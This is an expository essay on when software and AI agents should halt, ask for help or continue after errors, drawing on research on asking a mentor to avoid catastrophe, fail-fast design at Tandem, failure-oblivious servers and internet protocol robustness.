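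When an agent can ask for help instead of halting, it should weigh the expected loss from acting against the loss from asking. If a wrong action would lose a million units and a question would lose 5, the agent should ask whenever p, the probability that the action is wrong, is above five in a million. Nobody can estimate p that precisely in a new situation, so an agent that followed this rule would ask about almost everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether the agent could ever safely stop asking.

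In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any harm that can't be repaired. As with error-free runs, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole task is the product of these chances, so it shrinks as the task gets longer. The usual measure of an agent in learning theory is its average loss per step, which a rare disaster hardly changes over a long enough run.

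Plaut and colleagues assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They show that with only this assumption, in the worst case, an agent either has to keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often, and its total added risk compared with the mentor's falls towards zero as the time allowed grows.

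This result is encouraging, but an input can resemble familiar ones and still cause a failure. The flight plan that stopped both NATS computers contained an ordinary waypoint code that stood for two places. Both this agent and Cohen and Hutter's also need a mentor who can respond at every step, but Waymo's remote assistants fell behind during the San Francisco power cut.

### Fixing a predictable default in advance

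Kahan would decide what a program will do before anything goes wrong. He told Scientific American that he would welcome a better default than his own, but that there must be one, so that a program behaves predictably when its programmer hasn't specified anything else. Whoever chooses the default still has to guess how often continuing will give wrong results, but doesn't need a separate estimate for each unanticipated input.

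A predictable default also makes errors easier to catch, which raises d, because programmers know what to test for, such as NaN.

Kahan learned early how much work such preparation takes. In his first commercial programming job, he wrote a seat reservation system for Trans-Canada Air Lines on a computer that never ran for more than five minutes without an error. Most of the program was safeguards, checksums and recovery procedures.

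The programmer of a low-level function usually knows least about L and H. *Fail Fast, Fail Often* illustrates this with a function that copies a file between computers. Its programmer might want it to keep trying for an hour before giving up, but an immediate failure is far more useful if the calling program can get the same file from another server. The article recommends that each layer of software fail in clearly defined ways and leave recovery to its caller. Kalai and colleagues face a similar problem in setting penalties for wrong answers. Ideally the penalties would reflect the real harm, but that harm depends on the application and its users, so they propose a few standard targets instead.

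### What fail-fast and failure-tolerant designs assume

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether programs should stop at the first sign of trouble or work around it. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about costs. The values below are inferences from each side's arguments:

| Approach | Chance of catching an error later (d) | Loss from a missed error (L) | Cost of halting (H) |
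|---|---|---|---|
| Fail fast, with a spare ready | Low once the error has spread | High | Very low |
| Fail fast during development | Low, because later symptoms are hard to trace | High | Low, because a programmer is there to fix it |
| Continue through memory errors on a server | Unimportant if errors soon die out | Low | High, because users lose the service |
| Reject faulty messages in network protocols | Low, because tolerance hides faults | High over the years | Moderate, and lower once people fix the faults |

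### Stopping when a spare can take over

A fail-fast component either works properly or stops. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) explained how the computer maker Tandem built reliable systems from such components. Each program checked its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stopped if it found an error. A second copy then took over, often within milliseconds. On conventional systems, a failure typically caused an outage of about 90 minutes.

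If the spare reduces H from 5 to 0.05 while L stays at 100, the threshold for halting falls from 5% to 0.05%, so it makes sense to halt even on slight suspicion.

This works only if the second copy doesn't fail too. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems and found that only 1 of 132 software faults recurred when the second copy retried the operation. Thorough testing had already removed most of the bugs that appear every time, and the rest tended to depend on rare timing or hardware conditions.

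An input that the software can't handle will usually stop the second copy too, as it did on Ariane 5 and at NATS. Gray's evidence supports halting after a temporary fault, but after an unforeseen input the second copy may not reduce H at all unless the system also sets that input aside.

Fail-fast design also depends on detecting faults quickly. Helland, in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!*, warns about cloud servers that slow to less than 1% of their normal speed but still report that they are working, which holds up everyone else's work. Helland recommends systems that can use an answer from any of several servers, even a slightly old one. This is fine for product reviews in an online shop, but not for a file system that can be corrupted if two servers both act as leader.

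### Stopping while a programmer is watching

Shore argues in *Fail Fast* that programs which automatically work around errors fail later in mysterious ways, and that failing immediately and visibly leads to fewer defects. A reader objected that a program can fail too fast. If a settings file lacks ten entries and the program stops at the first one it finds missing, a user may have to restart it ten times to find them all.

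In *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, Shore (2005) replied that he had imagined a file that only developers edit. For users, he would add a tool that reports all the problems at once, and keep the immediate failure as a safeguard against bugs in that tool. His advice therefore assumes a low H, and he changes the design when H would be higher for users.

### Servers that continue through memory errors

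Programs written in C can accidentally write data outside the memory set aside for it, which may crash them or let an attacker take control. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler that makes programs continue instead of halting after such errors. The compiled program discards the invalid writes, and if it tries to read from an invalid location, it gets an invented number.

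They tested five widely used programs, including the Apache web server and three email programs, with inputs that trigger known errors. For each program, they compared the ordinary version, a version that stops at the first memory error and the version that continues.

The mail reader Pine shows the difference most clearly. A message with an unusual sender field crashed the ordinary version and halted the checking version, so users of either couldn't read any mail until they removed the field from the mail file with another program. The version that continued cut the field short in the list of messages, where it wouldn't have fit anyway, and displayed it correctly when the user opened the message.

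The mail server Sendmail made a memory error every time it checked for messages, so the version that stopped at errors couldn't run at all. Apache could already replace a stopped process with a new one, much as Tandem's systems switched to a spare. But in a test that flooded Apache with harmful requests, the version that continued after errors handled about 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the version that stopped and restarted.

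The choice of invented numbers sometimes mattered. Midnight Commander, a file manager, searched for a "/" past the end of its data and would have searched forever if the invented numbers had never included one. The compiler therefore supplies a sequence that runs through all the small integers, including the one that represents "/".

Rinard and colleagues attribute their method's success to short *error propagation distances*. A server handles one request and moves on to the next, so a mistake in one rarely affects another. They expected the method to suit many numerical programs less well, because one error can spread through most of the calculation. For the same reason, an invented number is riskier in an agent's long task than in a list of emails.

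They also worried that programmers who rely on this protection would become less careful, and suggested banning it during development. Their compiler can log each memory error, but they admit that making errors less harmful reduces the incentive to fix them.

### How tolerance makes faults permanent

This incentive matters more when many organisations write software that has to work together. The early internet followed the *robustness principle*, that programs should be strict about what they send and tolerant of what they receive. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, argues that programs should usually not silently tolerate unexpected messages.

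If existing programs accept a faulty message, new software that sends it will appear to work. Once enough software sends such messages, every new program has to accept them too, and the fault becomes part of the standard in practice. If most existing programs reject the message, the new software's developers notice the problem immediately and fix it. Both situations tend to sustain themselves, so early decisions about whether to accept faulty messages have lasting effects.

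Rejecting inputs that the rules allow can also entrench a fault. Some widely used servers closed an encrypted connection if the last optional item in its opening message was empty, even though the message was valid. Developers of other software had to learn about this bug and always put a non-empty item last.

Thomson and Schinazi base their argument on experience with internet protocols, not on a controlled comparison, and they accept exceptions. The protocol networks use to tell each other about available routes originally required a router to reset its connection after an invalid update. Many routers instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted this practice. The Board approved the document with broad but not unanimous support, because some people doubted that its advice applied in every situation.

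Their argument accounts for recurring faults, which the cost rule misses because it treats each input separately. Suppose a fault has a 3% chance of causing an unnoticed loss of 100. The average loss from continuing is 3 and the loss from halting is 5, so the rule favours continuing. But if the same fault will occur 20 times unless somebody repairs it, continuing leads to an average total loss of 60. Halting once and repairing the fault, at a further loss of 20, brings the total to only 25. This advantage depends on the repair, which is why Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update. If nobody can repair the fault, halting all 20 times leads to a loss of 100, so continuing is better.
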